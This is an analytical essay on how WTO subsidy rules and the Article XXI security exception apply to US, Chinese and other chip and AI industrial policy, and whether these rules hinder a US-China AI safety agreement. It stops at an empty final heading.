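Any other specific subsidy is "actionable", meaning a government may give it as long as it doesn't harm another member. A member that is losing sales to subsidised goods can complain to the WTO, and if it wins, the subsidising government must either end the subsidy or remove the harm. An importing country can also act without a WTO ruling. If it investigates and finds that subsidised imports are injuring its own producers, it can impose a countervailing duty, which is an extra tariff no larger than the subsidy.

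Suppose country A gives a chip factory $2 billion, and country B spreads that sum over the ten years it expects the factory to run. If the factory makes 100 million chips a year, the subsidy comes to $2 a chip, so B can charge an extra duty of up to $2 on each one it imports. If B has no chip makers of its own, it can't charge this duty.

Until 2000 the agreement also protected some subsidies from any challenge. According to Naidu, this category included aid for up to 75% of the cost of industrial research, which would have covered much public spending on AI. African governments want to revive the category, with higher limits, to help poorer countries industrialise.

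### A grant, a tax break and a share purchase

*Revival of Industrial Policy* (Lee, 2025) reports that the companies awarded CHIPS Act grants include Intel ($7.9 billion), Taiwan's TSMC ($6.6 billion) and South Korea's Samsung ($4.7 billion). These grants are plainly subsidies, since the companies don't have to repay the money and other industries couldn't apply for it. But the ban doesn't cover them, because the factories must be in the United States but don't have to use American goods. Intel, for example, can use Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. The same goes for a separate tax credit for building chip factories, which Congress raised from 25% to 35% of the cost in 2025. The credit has no overall cap, so it may cost more than the grants.

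Kim argues that subsidies like these also breach the GATT's duties not to discriminate, in Articles I and III. That seems too broad for an ordinary production grant, because Article III lets governments limit subsidies to domestic producers. China might have a stronger case against the "guardrails", a Commerce Department rule that limits recipients' ability to expand chip production in China or do joint research with Chinese organisations. It would still have to show that the rule disadvantages Chinese goods, since Articles I and III don't protect investment or research partnerships.

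A data-centre tax break is even harder to challenge. Many American states exempt data-centre operators from sales tax on their servers. The exemption is probably a specific subsidy, and a state's subsidies count as the country's. But the SCM Agreement deals with trade in goods, and a data centre sells services, which other countries cannot hit with countervailing duties. The GATS contains little more on subsidies than a promise to negotiate. Its duty to treat foreign suppliers equally applies to subsidies in the sectors a country has listed, but a tax break open to foreign operators satisfies that duty.

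The answer changes if the tax break depends on whose chips the data centre uses. In late 2025 the press reported that several Chinese provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that ran on Chinese chips. If the reports are right, the discount is a banned subsidy even though data centres sell services, because it gives them a reason to avoid imported goods.

The share purchase is the least certain of the three to count as a subsidy. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grant money it had awarded but not yet paid. Under the SCM Agreement, buying shares benefits a company only if the purchase departs from the usual practice of private investors. The government paid $20.47 a share when the market price was nearly $25 and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had agreed a few days earlier to pay $23. On those prices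 the government got a bargain, and Intel gave up shares for money it had expected to receive as grants. A challenger could reply that SoftBank and other investors were already counting on the government to rescue Intel, so their prices show little about what a purely private investor would have paid. The $2.2 billion that Intel had already received as grants is a subsidy in any case.

Governments have imposed duties over a share deal in the chip industry before. In 2001 the creditors of Hynix, a struggling South Korean maker of memory chips, swapped some of its debt for shares. The United States decided that the South Korean government had directed the rescue, and in 2003 it imposed countervailing duties of 44% on Hynix's chips. The EU also imposed duties. South Korea challenged the American duties at the WTO, and the Appellate Body largely sided with the United States.

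### Can Article XXI excuse a banned subsidy?

The SCM Agreement has no security exception, so a government that ties a subsidy to domestic goods would have to rely on the one in Article XXI of the GATT. In the dispute over its Inflation Reduction Act, the United States argued that it could do so. *The U.S. Argument that GATT Article XX Applies to Non-GATT Goods Agreements* reproduces the main passages of that argument, which covers Article XXI as well as the general exceptions in Article XX.

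The United States relies mainly on Article 32.1 of the SCM Agreement, which bars a member from taking specific action against another member's subsidy "except in accordance with the provisions of GATT 1994". A footnote still allows members to act under other relevant GATT provisions. The United States reasons that a measure covered by Article XXI is in accordance with the GATT, so the SCM Agreement allows it. It also counts 24 other references to the GATT in the agreement.

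The United States also argues more broadly that, because the SCM Agreement elaborates on subsidy rules already in the GATT, it is "untenable" that negotiators would have kept the exceptions for the basic rules but not for the detailed ones. *Questions and Responses in DS623 on Non-Market Policies* (2025) quotes the US evidence from the negotiations, which began in 1986. The GATT's staff listed problems with the existing subsidy rules, and the chairman later circulated a checklist of issues to negotiate. Neither document mentioned the exceptions, so the United States concludes that nobody wanted to remove them.

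Article 32.1 only weakly supports this. It limits what a country may do against another country's subsidy, such as charging extra duties, and has no obvious bearing on how a country defends its own. Many of the 24 references are to the GATT's articles on subsidies and countervailing duties rather than its exceptions. Article XXI also begins "Nothing in this Agreement", which refers to the GATT.

The SCM Agreement has no clause applying the GATT's exceptions, and the omission looks deliberate because two other agreements from the same talks have one. The WTO's agreement on import licensing expressly applies Article XXI, and its agreement on investment measures applies all the GATT's exceptions. A general note to the WTO's agreements on goods also provides that a more specialised agreement prevails if it conflicts with the GATT.

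The Appellate Body never decided whether Article XXI covers subsidies, but it ruled twice on whether China could invoke Article XX outside the GATT. The first case, decided in 2009, concerned restrictions on imports of books and films that broke the terms on which China joined the WTO. The Appellate Body let China invoke Article XX because those terms preserved its right to regulate trade. In 2012 it refused to let China invoke Article XX for its export taxes on raw materials, because China's promise on export taxes had no such wording. On this approach, a GATT exception applies to another text only if that text's wording allows it.

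The reply is better on the wording, but the American argument makes more practical sense. If Article XXI doesn't apply to the SCM Agreement, a government worried about sabotage could legally ban foreign components from its missile factories, but couldn't take the milder step of offering the factories a bonus for choosing domestic ones. The blogger sympathises with the American view for similar reasons, but calls it "a lonely case".

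### The ruling on the Inflation Reduction Act

The Inflation Reduction Act, also passed in 2022, subsidises clean energy through tax credits. A solar farm that costs $100 million might get a credit of $30 million, or $40 million if it uses enough American materials. To earn the extra $10 million, all its structural steel and iron must be American, along with a share of its manufactured parts that rises from 40% to 55%. China complained to the WTO in March 2024 (DS623).

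The bonus is a clear example of a subsidy tied to domestic goods, and the United States didn't contest any of the breaches. It defended the bonus only under Article XX(a), the exception for public morals. It argued that China had come to dominate renewable energy through forced labour, theft, coercion and unfair competition, and that all of these offended American morals.

The panel rejected this defence on 30 January 2026. As *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* (Zhou, 2026) explains, the panel accepted that forced labour and theft were moral concerns but found that the bonus wasn't designed to address them. A company that built with Chinese steel lost the bonus but still got the ordinary credit, and a company that used Canadian or Japanese steel lost the bonus too. American officials had also promoted the law as economic policy and had hardly mentioned morals.

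China also cited the CHIPS Act and an executive order on AI "dominance" in the case, as evidence that the United States was itself doing what it called immoral. Galbraith and Wu (2026), in *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*, note that the panel relied on this evidence when it refused to treat unfair competition as a moral concern. The Roosevelt Institute's *The World Trade Organization Rules Against Biden's Clean Energy Law* (2026) argues that the United States passed over better defences, such as protecting human, animal and plant life.

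The United States defended only one part of the law on national security grounds. This was the rule that denied the electric car tax credit to cars with a "foreign entity of concern" in their supply chain, a category that includes companies controlled by the Chinese government. The US trade representative's office called this exclusion "expressly a matter of U.S. national security" (USTR, 2025). Congress then ended the credit, and China dropped its claim against it in October 2025, so the panel never considered Article XXI.

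The panel also did not need to decide whether the GATT's exceptions can excuse a breach of the SCM Agreement, because the morals defence did not meet the exception's own requirements. Zhou, Naidu, and Galbraith and Wu all discuss the ruling in detail, and none reports a decision on that point, so the question still seems open.

The panel told the United States to withdraw the bonus by 1 October 2026. On 23 February, the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Adoption of the ruling came off the agenda of the next day's meeting, according to *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*, a WTO summary republished by SUFE, a Shanghai university. Because the ruling was not adopted, the October deadline never became binding.

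### Would a security defence work for the CHIPS Act?

Galbraith and Wu think the ruling may push governments towards Article XXI, which gives them more discretion. The CHIPS Act has the documentary record that the morals defence lacked. Kim traces the law to a 2021 White House review, which warned that the United States made too few chips to be sure of meeting its security needs. Members of Congress from both parties then made the same argument.

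Kim nevertheless expects the defence to fail, because panels have reserved the exception for war or a complete break in relations. That slightly overstates what panels require, but the conclusion is right for the emergency clause. The 2021 chip shortage prevented the production of 7.7 million cars, but it was a supply problem rather than a crisis between states. Panels rejected a similar defence, based on a steel glut, in 2022. Lee also doubts that national security would justify the subsidies.

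The clause on military supplies could cover some of the money. About $3.2 billion of what the government paid for its Intel shares came from a programme to make chips for the Pentagon, and trade in those chips clearly supplies a military establishment. TSMC's factory in Arizona mostly serves companies such as Apple and Nvidia, so its link to military supply is much weaker. The clause covers "traffic" in goods, so the United States would also have to argue that a grant to build a factory relates to the later trade in what the factory makes.

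The exceptions matter only if the CHIPS Act breaks a rule. A production grant doesn't breach the SCM Agreement until another member shows that it has caused harm, and no member has tried to show this for CHIPS Act grants.

### Why the chip subsidies survive

China protested about the CHIPS Act at the WTO in 2023 but hasn't brought a case against it. Lee suggests that nobody has used the SCM Agreement against such laws because the other big producers are subsidising their own companies.

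China's third national chip fund opened in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The European Chips Act aims to raise €43 billion, some of it from private investors. Kim also lists $55 billion in South Korean tax incentives, $26 billion in Japanese spending and $25 billion in Indian spending. Japan later promised more than 10 trillion yen, about $65 billion, for chips and AI by 2030.

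But fear of a countersuit can't be the whole explanation. Lee says the same about the Inflation Reduction Act, yet China challenged that law despite heavily subsidising clean energy itself. The CHIPS Act is harder to challenge. China could prove a banned subsidy from the text of the Inflation Reduction Act, but to win against the CHIPS Act it would have to show that American factories, some of them unfinished, had already taken sales from Chinese firms or pushed down their prices.

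China's other complaints fit this explanation, because they also concern rules that favour local goods. In February 2026 it obtained a panel on Indian measures for batteries and electric vehicles. Naidu reports that in April China objected in a WTO committee to a draft EU law that would tie public support to goods "Made in EU".

The United States would face a similar problem if it challenged China's chip fund. The fund mostly buys shares, so the United States would have to show that private investors would not have bought them on the same terms. It would also have to show that the fund is a "public body". The Appellate Body ruled in 2011 that state ownership isn't enough to make an entity a public body, and that the entity must exercise government authority. The United States has criticised this ruling ever since.

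Countervailing duties avoid some of these difficulties and don't need a working appeal court. In October 2024, for example, the EU imposed duties of up to 35.3% on electric cars from China. Countervailing duties are less useful against chips, because chips often cross borders inside phones and servers, where a duty on chips doesn't apply.

The security exception has therefore not protected any of these subsidies so far. Ordinary chip grants remain in place mainly because the rules permit them until someone proves harm, and to a lesser extent because the likely complainants give similar grants. For banned subsidies, the United States was able to avoid any duty to withdraw a bonus it had admitted was illegal because there was no appeal court.

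By contrast, an earlier dispute over chips was settled within four months. In 2004 the United States complained that China charged 17% value-added tax on chips but refunded most of it to companies that made them in China. China agreed to end the refunds before a panel had met. The Appellate Body was working then, and China had been a WTO member for less than three years.

### Tariffs on imported chips

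Tariffs can help a domestic chip industry without public spending, but the United States does need the security exception to justify its chip tariffs. Article II of the GATT bars each member from charging tariffs above the maximums it has promised. Under the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, the United States promised to charge no tariffs on semiconductors. Its 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, including H200s bound for China, has broken that promise since January 2026.

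The United States imposed this tariff under the same security law as its steel tariffs, and a shortage of American chip factories is no more an emergency than the steel glut was. The clause on military supplies would be more useful for defending a tariff on chips used in weapons, but a panel would have trouble seeing how taxing chips bound for Tencent helps supply a military.

In January the White House said that wider chip tariffs might follow, along with relief for companies that invest in American chip production. The same month it offered Taiwan similar terms, which let companies that build factories in the United States import a quota of chips free of the security tariffs. Such relief is itself a subsidy, because the government gives up revenue. It may also discriminate between countries by favouring chips from those where the investing companies already have factories.

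Canada lost a case in 2000 over a similar scheme, which let certain carmakers import cars duty-free if they also made enough cars in Canada. The Appellate Body found that the scheme favoured cars from some countries over others, and that it was a banned export subsidy because carmakers that exported more could import more cars duty-free. If American tariff relief came to depend on exports, or on buying American chips, it would be a banned subsidy too. The United States could invoke Article XXI to defend the tariff, but to defend the relief it would first have to show that Article XXI applies to the SCM Agreement.

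## Do the exceptions push states to treat AI as a security contest?

American officials describe chip factories as a matter of national security, although most subsidies for them need no security exception. So the exception can't be the only reason governments talk this way. It may still encourage them, because calling a trade restriction a security measure gives a government a legal defence it wouldn't have if it called the restriction industrial policy.

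### How an issue becomes a security issue

The political scientist Ole Wæver set out the idea of securitization in 1995 and developed it fully with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argued that an issue becomes a security issue when someone successfully presents it as one. A speaker with authority, usually a government, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence and asks for measures that the normal rules would forbid. The threatened thing, which they call the "referent object", is often a state, but it can also be an economy, a culture or humanity.

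A speaker's claim that something is a security threat succeeds only if the audience accepts it, as E-International Relations' *Does Security exist outside of the speech act?* explains. Buzan and Wæver's later definition of securitization, quoted in Stritzel (2007), requires a political community "to treat something as an existential threat to a valued referent object".

The American chip controls of 2022 fit this pattern. The Biden administration claimed that China's military use of AI threatened the security of the United States. Congress accepted the claim, and the Netherlands and Japan later adopted similar controls. The exceptional measure was a sales ban, which trade rules would normally forbid.

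The theory applies whether or not a threat is real, and it doesn't require an enemy. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence but named no hostile country. A government treats AI as a security contest when it sees another state's AI as the danger.

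### Three explanations that could be wrong

Governments may label more measures as security measures because Article XXI makes those measures easier to defend legally. If this is right, we would expect governments to use the label mostly for measures that would otherwise break trade rules, to use it less when it stops helping them in court, and to plead security against a complaint whenever they plausibly can.

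Lock-in works more slowly. Once a government has called something a security matter, it sets up offices and budgets to deal with it, and no minister wants to be blamed for weakening the country's security. The exception contributes by allowing the original measure. If this account is right, security measures will outlast other measures and lead to more security measures, and governments will rarely give them up in negotiations.

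A sceptic would say that rivalry alone explains why states treat AI as a security contest. The United States and China compete for power, AI is useful to armies, and "securitization" is only a name for what rivals do. If so, security measures should follow hostility between states, even where trade law forbids nothing and states need no exception. Evidence that equally hostile states behave differently under different trade rules would count against this view.

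### More measures carry the label

Governments cite security more often than they did. Global Trade Alert, a Swiss-based group that monitors trade policy, records the reasons governments give for subsidies, tariffs, export controls and other industrial policies. The governments of the G7 countries, South Korea and Australia cited security or geopolitics for 26% of their measures in 2023 and 2024. By the middle of 2025 the share for that year was 63%, according to Martín Espejo (2025), in *The Evolution of Western Industrial Policy From Climate Goals to Geopolitical Strategy*. The share for which they cited climate fell from 29% to 12%.

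Some of this is relabelling. *Losing the Green Edge* (Martín Espejo, 2025) counted 763 new measures worldwide in the first half of 2025, against 802 a year earlier, so governments were giving different reasons without introducing more measures. But relabelling doesn't explain the change in the kinds of measures they used. Among Western policies on green technology, subsidies fell from 68% to 32% of the total, while import barriers rose from under 4% to 48%.

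The counts are of limited use here because they cover all industrial policy, of which AI is only a part, and give a small grant the same weight as a ban on chip sales. Figures on trade volumes help with the weighting. The WTO links $2.35 trillion of affected imports, 9.9% of the world total, to trade developments since early 2025, which include measures that governments took on national and economic security grounds. Angeles and Sancho (2026), in *GTA Monthly Roundup*, list tighter export controls and faster support for AI and chips among the main trends of June 2026.

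### Are governments after legal cover?

Martín Espejo (2026), in *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition*, compared the reasons that China, the EU and the United States gave for different kinds of measure between 2009 and 2024. All three were far more likely to cite security for import and export restrictions than for subsidies. This fits the legal-cover explanation well. Restrictions usually need a justification under trade law and subsidies usually don't, so governments that cite security for legal reasons should do so mainly for restrictions.

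Rivalry would also explain this pattern. An export ban hurts a particular country, and a government that wants to do that will probably talk about security. To separate the two explanations, we need cases where they predict different outcomes, and most of those cases are evidence against the legal cover explanation.

*Legal and Policy Responses to National Security Measures in International Economic Law* (Hrynkiv) identifies 2017 as the point when states began to invoke Article XXI freely. The article's wording has been the same since 1947, so the wording alone can't explain the change. In the early decades, according to *Let's Agree to Disagree* (Pinchis-Paulsen, 2022), governments carefully presented their security concerns as trade interests, the reverse of what they do now. The exception was available, but the politics of the time made trade the more respectable reason.

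The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the exceptions push governments to invoke security. *Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis* (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) assembles 34,248 measures from 2009 to 2023 and finds that the trend in trade-distorting measures changed most sharply in November 2019. In April 2019 the WTO had adopted the ruling on Russia's transit limits, which showed governments that panels would check their security claims. From December, a losing government could block a ruling by appealing "into the void", whatever it had called its measure. Both events made the security label less useful in WTO disputes, yet governments used it more in the years that followed.

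This evidence isn't decisive, because the pandemic began at almost the same time and governments also began adopting measures with other motives more quickly. Russia's easy win may also have led governments to consider using the exception for the first time.

The difference between the EU and the United States is stronger evidence against the idea that the exceptions push states to cite security. Legal cover should matter most to governments that intend to obey WTO rules, and the EU supports binding rulings much more than the United States, which denies that panels can review security claims. Yet only 34% of EU measures cited security in early 2025, compared with 63% for the wider Western group. The United States, which has the least use for legal cover, turned most sharply to security after 2020.

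In the dispute over its clean-energy tax credits, the United States also invoked the security exception for only one rule, on Chinese suppliers, and defended everything else on public morals grounds. It held that invoking the exception ended the panel's review, and in USTR's *United States Second Written Submission* (2025) it even denied that it had to say which part of Article XXI(b) it was relying on. A government that only wanted to win would have invoked the exception for everything, and the United States could have cited USTR's complaints about "economic security risks" from China's dominance to support this. Zhou notes that the panel found security concerns in the measures and counted this against the morals defence.

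Perhaps the United States was saving the national security claim for cases where it would look sincere. If so, governments lose some credibility when they call something a security matter, which limits how often they do it.

American law better explains why American officials call trade measures security matters. The steel and chip tariffs rest on Section 232 of a 1962 trade act, which lets the president impose tariffs without a new vote in Congress on imports that threaten national security. Lester (2025), in *Beware the “Securitization” of Trade Policy*, counted fourteen open cases under the section, including one on "upholstered wooden products". An official who wants a quick tariff on such products has to call them a security matter, and would have to do so even if the WTO didn't exist. So legal justification does matter, but Washington cares most about justification under domestic law.

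The wording of government policies also suggests that Article XXI has limited influence. *Running up that hill* (Fetzer, Martinez and Tao, 2026) uses a language model to compare industrial-policy documents from the G7 countries and China. Advanced technology, including AI, was the objective the documents mentioned most and the one on which their language differed most. If governments were all drafting with Article XXI in mind, their language should be more alike. However, the documents are of different types, including American statutes, a Canadian budget and a Chinese five-year plan, and none was written for a WTO panel.

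Aaronson's *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (2025) finds similar variation in governments' reasons for controlling data. The United States, Canada and the EU mostly cite national security, China cites both national security and social stability, and India has relied on social stability and human rights. All are WTO members with the same security exception for services.

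Ahmed makes the best case that the exceptions do push states this way. Before 2019, a government could restrict trade first and think of a security reason only if someone complained. Now that panels ask for a plausible link between the measure and the threat, it is safer to write the threat into the measure from the start. Ahmed adds that Canada benefits legally from acting alongside its allies, because a shared reason looks more credible than one it gives alone. The argument seems plausible for Canada, which expects to have to defend its measures. However, Ahmed doesn't compare the texts of measures from before and after 2019, and the argument applies less well to the United States, which wrote the most important AI controls and rejects the panels' test.

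### Does the label stick?

The lock-in explanation predicts that security measures last. Martín Espejo's 2026 study measured the share of measures still in force a year after they began. For export restrictions, the kind governments most often justify on security grounds, that share was about half before 2020. It has since risen above 80% in China and the United States and to nearly 100% in the EU.

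But import restrictions also carry the security label more often than they used to, and they haven't become more durable. In the EU, the share that survived a year fell from about three-quarters to two-thirds. Almost all subsidies survive, though they carry the label least often. So something other than the label must explain much of why measures last. A subsidy lasts because a law promises the money for several years. An export control lasts partly because companies rearrange their suppliers around it, which makes lifting it disruptive too.

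Evenett and colleagues found stronger evidence for lock-in when they looked at how measures accumulate. Before 2020, a larger stock of past measures for a given country and product was associated with fewer new ones, whatever the motive. After 2020, this reversed for measures that cited security or supply-chain resilience. Each one already in place was associated with about 0.37 additional new ones the following year. For measures that cited climate or competitiveness, the relationship stayed negative.

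Lock-in would produce this pattern, which appears only with the security label. So would a worsening rivalry over a few products, since governments would keep returning to chips and magnets for as long as they quarrelled about them. The data for the later period cover only four years, which is too short to tell the two explanations apart.

Individual measures can be easy to withdraw. The United States suspended its ownership rule for Chinese companies in exchange for minerals, and now allows sales of the H200 chip for a 25% payment. Officials would presumably not accept payment for these sales if they saw the chip as a threat to the nation's existence. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (2025) describes export controls as changing from a narrow security tool into a broader instrument of trade policy.

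The laws and offices that control exports have lasted. The Commerce Department still decides each H200 licence and can start refusing them again. Lock-in seems to apply much more to laws and offices than to the particular restrictions those offices issue.

Two government AI institutes took new names in 2025. In Britain, the change narrowed the institute's remit but did not turn it into a tool of international rivalry. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on risks such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry. But it had already been testing models for chemical, biological and cyber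 risks, and it continued to study how to keep AI systems under human control. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and took on two tasks that are plainly about competition: assessing adversaries' AI systems and resisting foreign regulation that burdens American companies. That autumn it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which it judged less capable and less secure than American ones.

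The center's name doesn't include the word "security," however, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the change by complaining that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation. At the time, his department was itself using national security to stop chip sales. The American government seems to welcome national security as a reason for rules against Chinese AI companies but distrust it as a reason for rules on American ones. Neither government needed Article XXI for any of this, because testing a model doesn't restrict trade.

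### Rivalry without an exception

If rivalry drives security measures, we would expect them to fall on products that come from hostile countries. Evenett and colleagues measured hostility by how differently two states vote in the UN General Assembly. A country that buys most of its magnets from a state that usually votes the other way gets a high score for magnets. In the years before 2020, countries tended to introduce fewer measures for products with high scores, but in the most recent periods they introduced more.

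After 2020, governments tended to target products from distant states with measures that cited security or supply chains, and the tendency was about as strong for measures that cited climate. The sceptic would expect this if the stated reason doesn't matter much. But the tendency didn't hold for measures that cited competitiveness.

The Cold War provides a rough test of what states do without the exception. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the communist bloc through a committee called CoCom. Some members of the bloc belonged to the GATT, but the Soviet Union never did. The United States therefore owed it no equal treatment under the GATT and needed no exception to block computer exports to it, but still gave security as the reason for blocking them.

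The comparison is imperfect because the two economies hardly traded with each other. *Trade Law in an Era of Geopolitical Rivalry* (2026) quotes the trade lawyer Petros Mavroidis as saying that "this time is different". The United States and China both sit at the centre of the same trading system, so each now has far more trade commitments it could break and more use for a clause that excuses breaking them. But if a state behaves in much the same way with and without such a clause, the clause probably doesn't explain its behaviour.

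China has copied the American controls for reasons that also have little to do with the WTO. The Chinese government could restrict trade without national security laws, but Rao (2025), drawing on interviews, argues in *Signaling Through National Security Lawmaking* that it passes them as a signal to other governments. When the United States put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, China responded mainly with statements, which required no sacrifice and did not impress foreign governments. They take a law more seriously because it needs staff to run, imposes costs on companies, and leads the public to expect the government to act.

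A law also lets China threaten retaliation while postponing the damage that retaliating would do to its own interests. China shut supermarkets belonging to Lotte, a South Korean company, after South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system, which alarmed foreign investors China wanted to keep.

China's national security trade laws closely resemble American ones. In *China's Turn to National Security Lawfare* (2025), Rao matches China's export control rules, sanctions lists, investment screening and cybersecurity reviews to their American counterparts. China's rules even cover goods made abroad with Chinese technology, as the American foreign direct product rule does for American technology. Many of the Chinese laws are explicitly retaliatory, and they let officials decide how much can be exported and to whom.

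Signaling a threat can also pressure a government to act on it. If the United States ignores China's threat, China has to carry it out or lose credibility, and the United States may then respond with new controls. Rao thinks China's wide rare-earth controls of October 2025 were a step in this direction. The truce that followed suspended those controls but left the laws in place. This mechanism could entrench the contest even without Article XXI, although the exception gives both governments a respectable way to describe it. The evidence is limited because interviewees may make a government's motives sound more orderly than they were, and a ministry in a hurry might copy American law simply because it was already written.

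Chinese officials accuse the United States of stretching national security to cover ordinary commerce, and sometimes call the result "pan-securitized". The US national security tariffs on sofas suggest that they have a point. But China's own definition is at least as broad. Its National Security Law of 2015 replaced a narrower law from 1993 and, according to Takshashila Institution's *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (2026), made national security an "all-domain concept". The definition starts with the regime and also includes people's welfare and sustainable economic development. The United States took a similarly broad view in its 2017 national security strategy, which stated that "economic security is national security", according to Takshashila Institution's *Economic Security with American Characteristics*.

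The Chinese law came before any WTO ruling on Article XXI and seven years before the American chip controls, so neither can have caused it. The law also causes some difficulty for the sceptic, because its definition puts the regime first, which reflects the Communist Party's fear of losing power at home as well as its rivalry with the United States.

### What if the threat is real?

The strongest reply to the argument so far is that AI poses a real security danger. Armies use AI to analyse intelligence and choose targets, and advanced models can find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Chinese military bodies have bought American chips despite the ban. On this view, officials call AI a security matter because it is one, and the drafters of Article XXI wrote the clause for technologies like this.

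Much of this reply is right. A rise in security claims is not in itself evidence of abuse, and part of the rise would have happened anyway once AI became this capable. AI is also a poor example of the wider drift toward security claims, because the case for controlling the most powerful chips is much stronger than the case for controlling furniture.

The dangers of AI are a stronger reason to treat it as a security issue than as a contest between states. A model that helps an amateur make a pathogen, or one that escapes its developer's control, threatens both China and the United States. A government can take both dangers seriously and still conclude that it needs its rival's help. A real threat also doesn't justify every measure taken in its name.

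### How much the exceptions explain

Most of the turn to security in AI policy would probably have happened without the exceptions. If Article XXI disappeared, the United States would probably keep its chip controls, since it kept its steel tariffs after panels rejected its security defence of them. China would still have its security laws and its reasons for passing them.

Trade law still has an effect. Garcia-Santaolalla (2026), in *Trade Law and Economic Security*, argues that recent American practice doesn't show otherwise, because governments still use trade law to structure their disputes and align with partners even when it can't settle the disputes. The exceptions probably matter most to governments such as Canada's, which break trade rules reluctantly and want a reason that others will accept. Without Article XXI, some of them might have refused to follow the American controls, or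 demanded narrower ones.

The exceptions may also affect the kind of control a government chooses. A government worried about dangerous AI, wherever it comes from, could require a licence for every large chip export and grant one to any buyer, Chinese or Japanese, who accepts the same safety inspections. It would have to show under Article XX that the rule was necessary and even-handed. It could instead ban sales to one rival under Article XXI, which has neither requirement. The ban is easier to defend in law, although the licence rule does more to reduce the danger.

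*The securitisation of international economic law and 'global security'* (Mola, 2023) finds a similar bias in the EU's trade policy, where security clauses have grown to include non-military threats but still centre on the nation and cover few dangers that all countries share. Article XXI protects a member's "own" essential security interests, and its only clause for protecting everyone's covers measures under the UN Charter. There is no evidence yet that any government chose a ban over a safety rule for this reason, but a legal adviser choosing between the two would have good reason to recommend the ban.

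## Do they make an AI safety agreement harder to negotiate?

A ban on selling AI chips to one rival may be easier to defend legally than a safety rule that applies to every buyer. But that rival may also be the country an AI safety agreement most needs to include. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the strongest AI models, so an agreement that either government refused to join would leave much of the danger unaddressed.

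The argument that security exceptions make an AI safety agreement harder to negotiate rests on three claims. The first is that when a government defends trade controls as security measures, the country they target distrusts that government. The second is that the targeted country then refuses to discuss safety until the controls are lifted. The third is that governments used to judging their own security claims in trade will want the same freedom in an AI treaty, which would let each decide for itself when its promises apply.

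### Distrust

Chinese officials distrust the controls. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced its rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of repeatedly stretching the definition of national security, and China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

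If China thinks the United States uses "security" as an excuse to hold it back, it will probably suspect that "safety" is an excuse too. Other countries share the suspicion. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Pakistan told the UN Security Council in September that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries.

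Some American remarks make the suspicion look reasonable. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American AI companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July that safety talks would show Americans where China was succeeding and failing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that she asked whether the United States wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chu was arguing for talks, but her remarks would give a Chinese official who read them a good reason to say little at those talks.

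It is harder to show that the controls cause much of the distrust. The two countries also quarrel over Taiwan and spying, and they would distrust each other even without the controls. The timing of past agreements suggests that the controls alone don't stop the two countries from signing them. The United States tightened its chip rules on 17 October 2023. Two weeks later the United States, China and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from advanced AI.

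But letting foreign inspectors into a data centre requires far more trust than signing a declaration, which requires almost none because it obliges nobody to do anything. Neither government has offered the other anything like that access, so we can't tell from the record whether the controls would prevent it.

### Chips for safety

In issue linkage, a government makes a deal on one subject depend on a deal on another. Linkage can block agreements or make them possible.

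Suppose the United States wants China to accept a limit on dangerous AI training. The United States would gain 6 from the limit and China would lose 3, so China refuses. China wants looser chip controls, from which it would gain 5 and the United States would lose 4, so the United States refuses. If they agree to both, each gains 2. On these numbers, the controls make an agreement easier to negotiate because they give the United States something to offer.

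Suppose both countries also want a small measure that they could set up right away, such as a hotline for AI accidents, worth 1 to each. If China withholds its agreement to win concessions on chips, and the United States refuses to make them, neither gets the hotline. The second claim in the argument against the exceptions is that this will happen.

China has used linkage this way before. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan, putting its opposition to the sales ahead of the talks.

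Chips and AI safety are also more closely connected than Taiwan and nuclear talks, because an AI agreement would probably have to limit compute. If American companies had 10 million advanced chips and Chinese companies had 2 million, a freeze at those numbers would leave China with a fifth as many chips, and China would blame part of the gap on the export controls. China could ask for a common ceiling of, say, 6 million instead, but then the United States would have to switch off 4 million chips while China bought 4 million more. Chinese negotiators would therefore have to bring up the export controls even if they had no wish to use safety as a bargaining tool.

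### What the two governments said about chips

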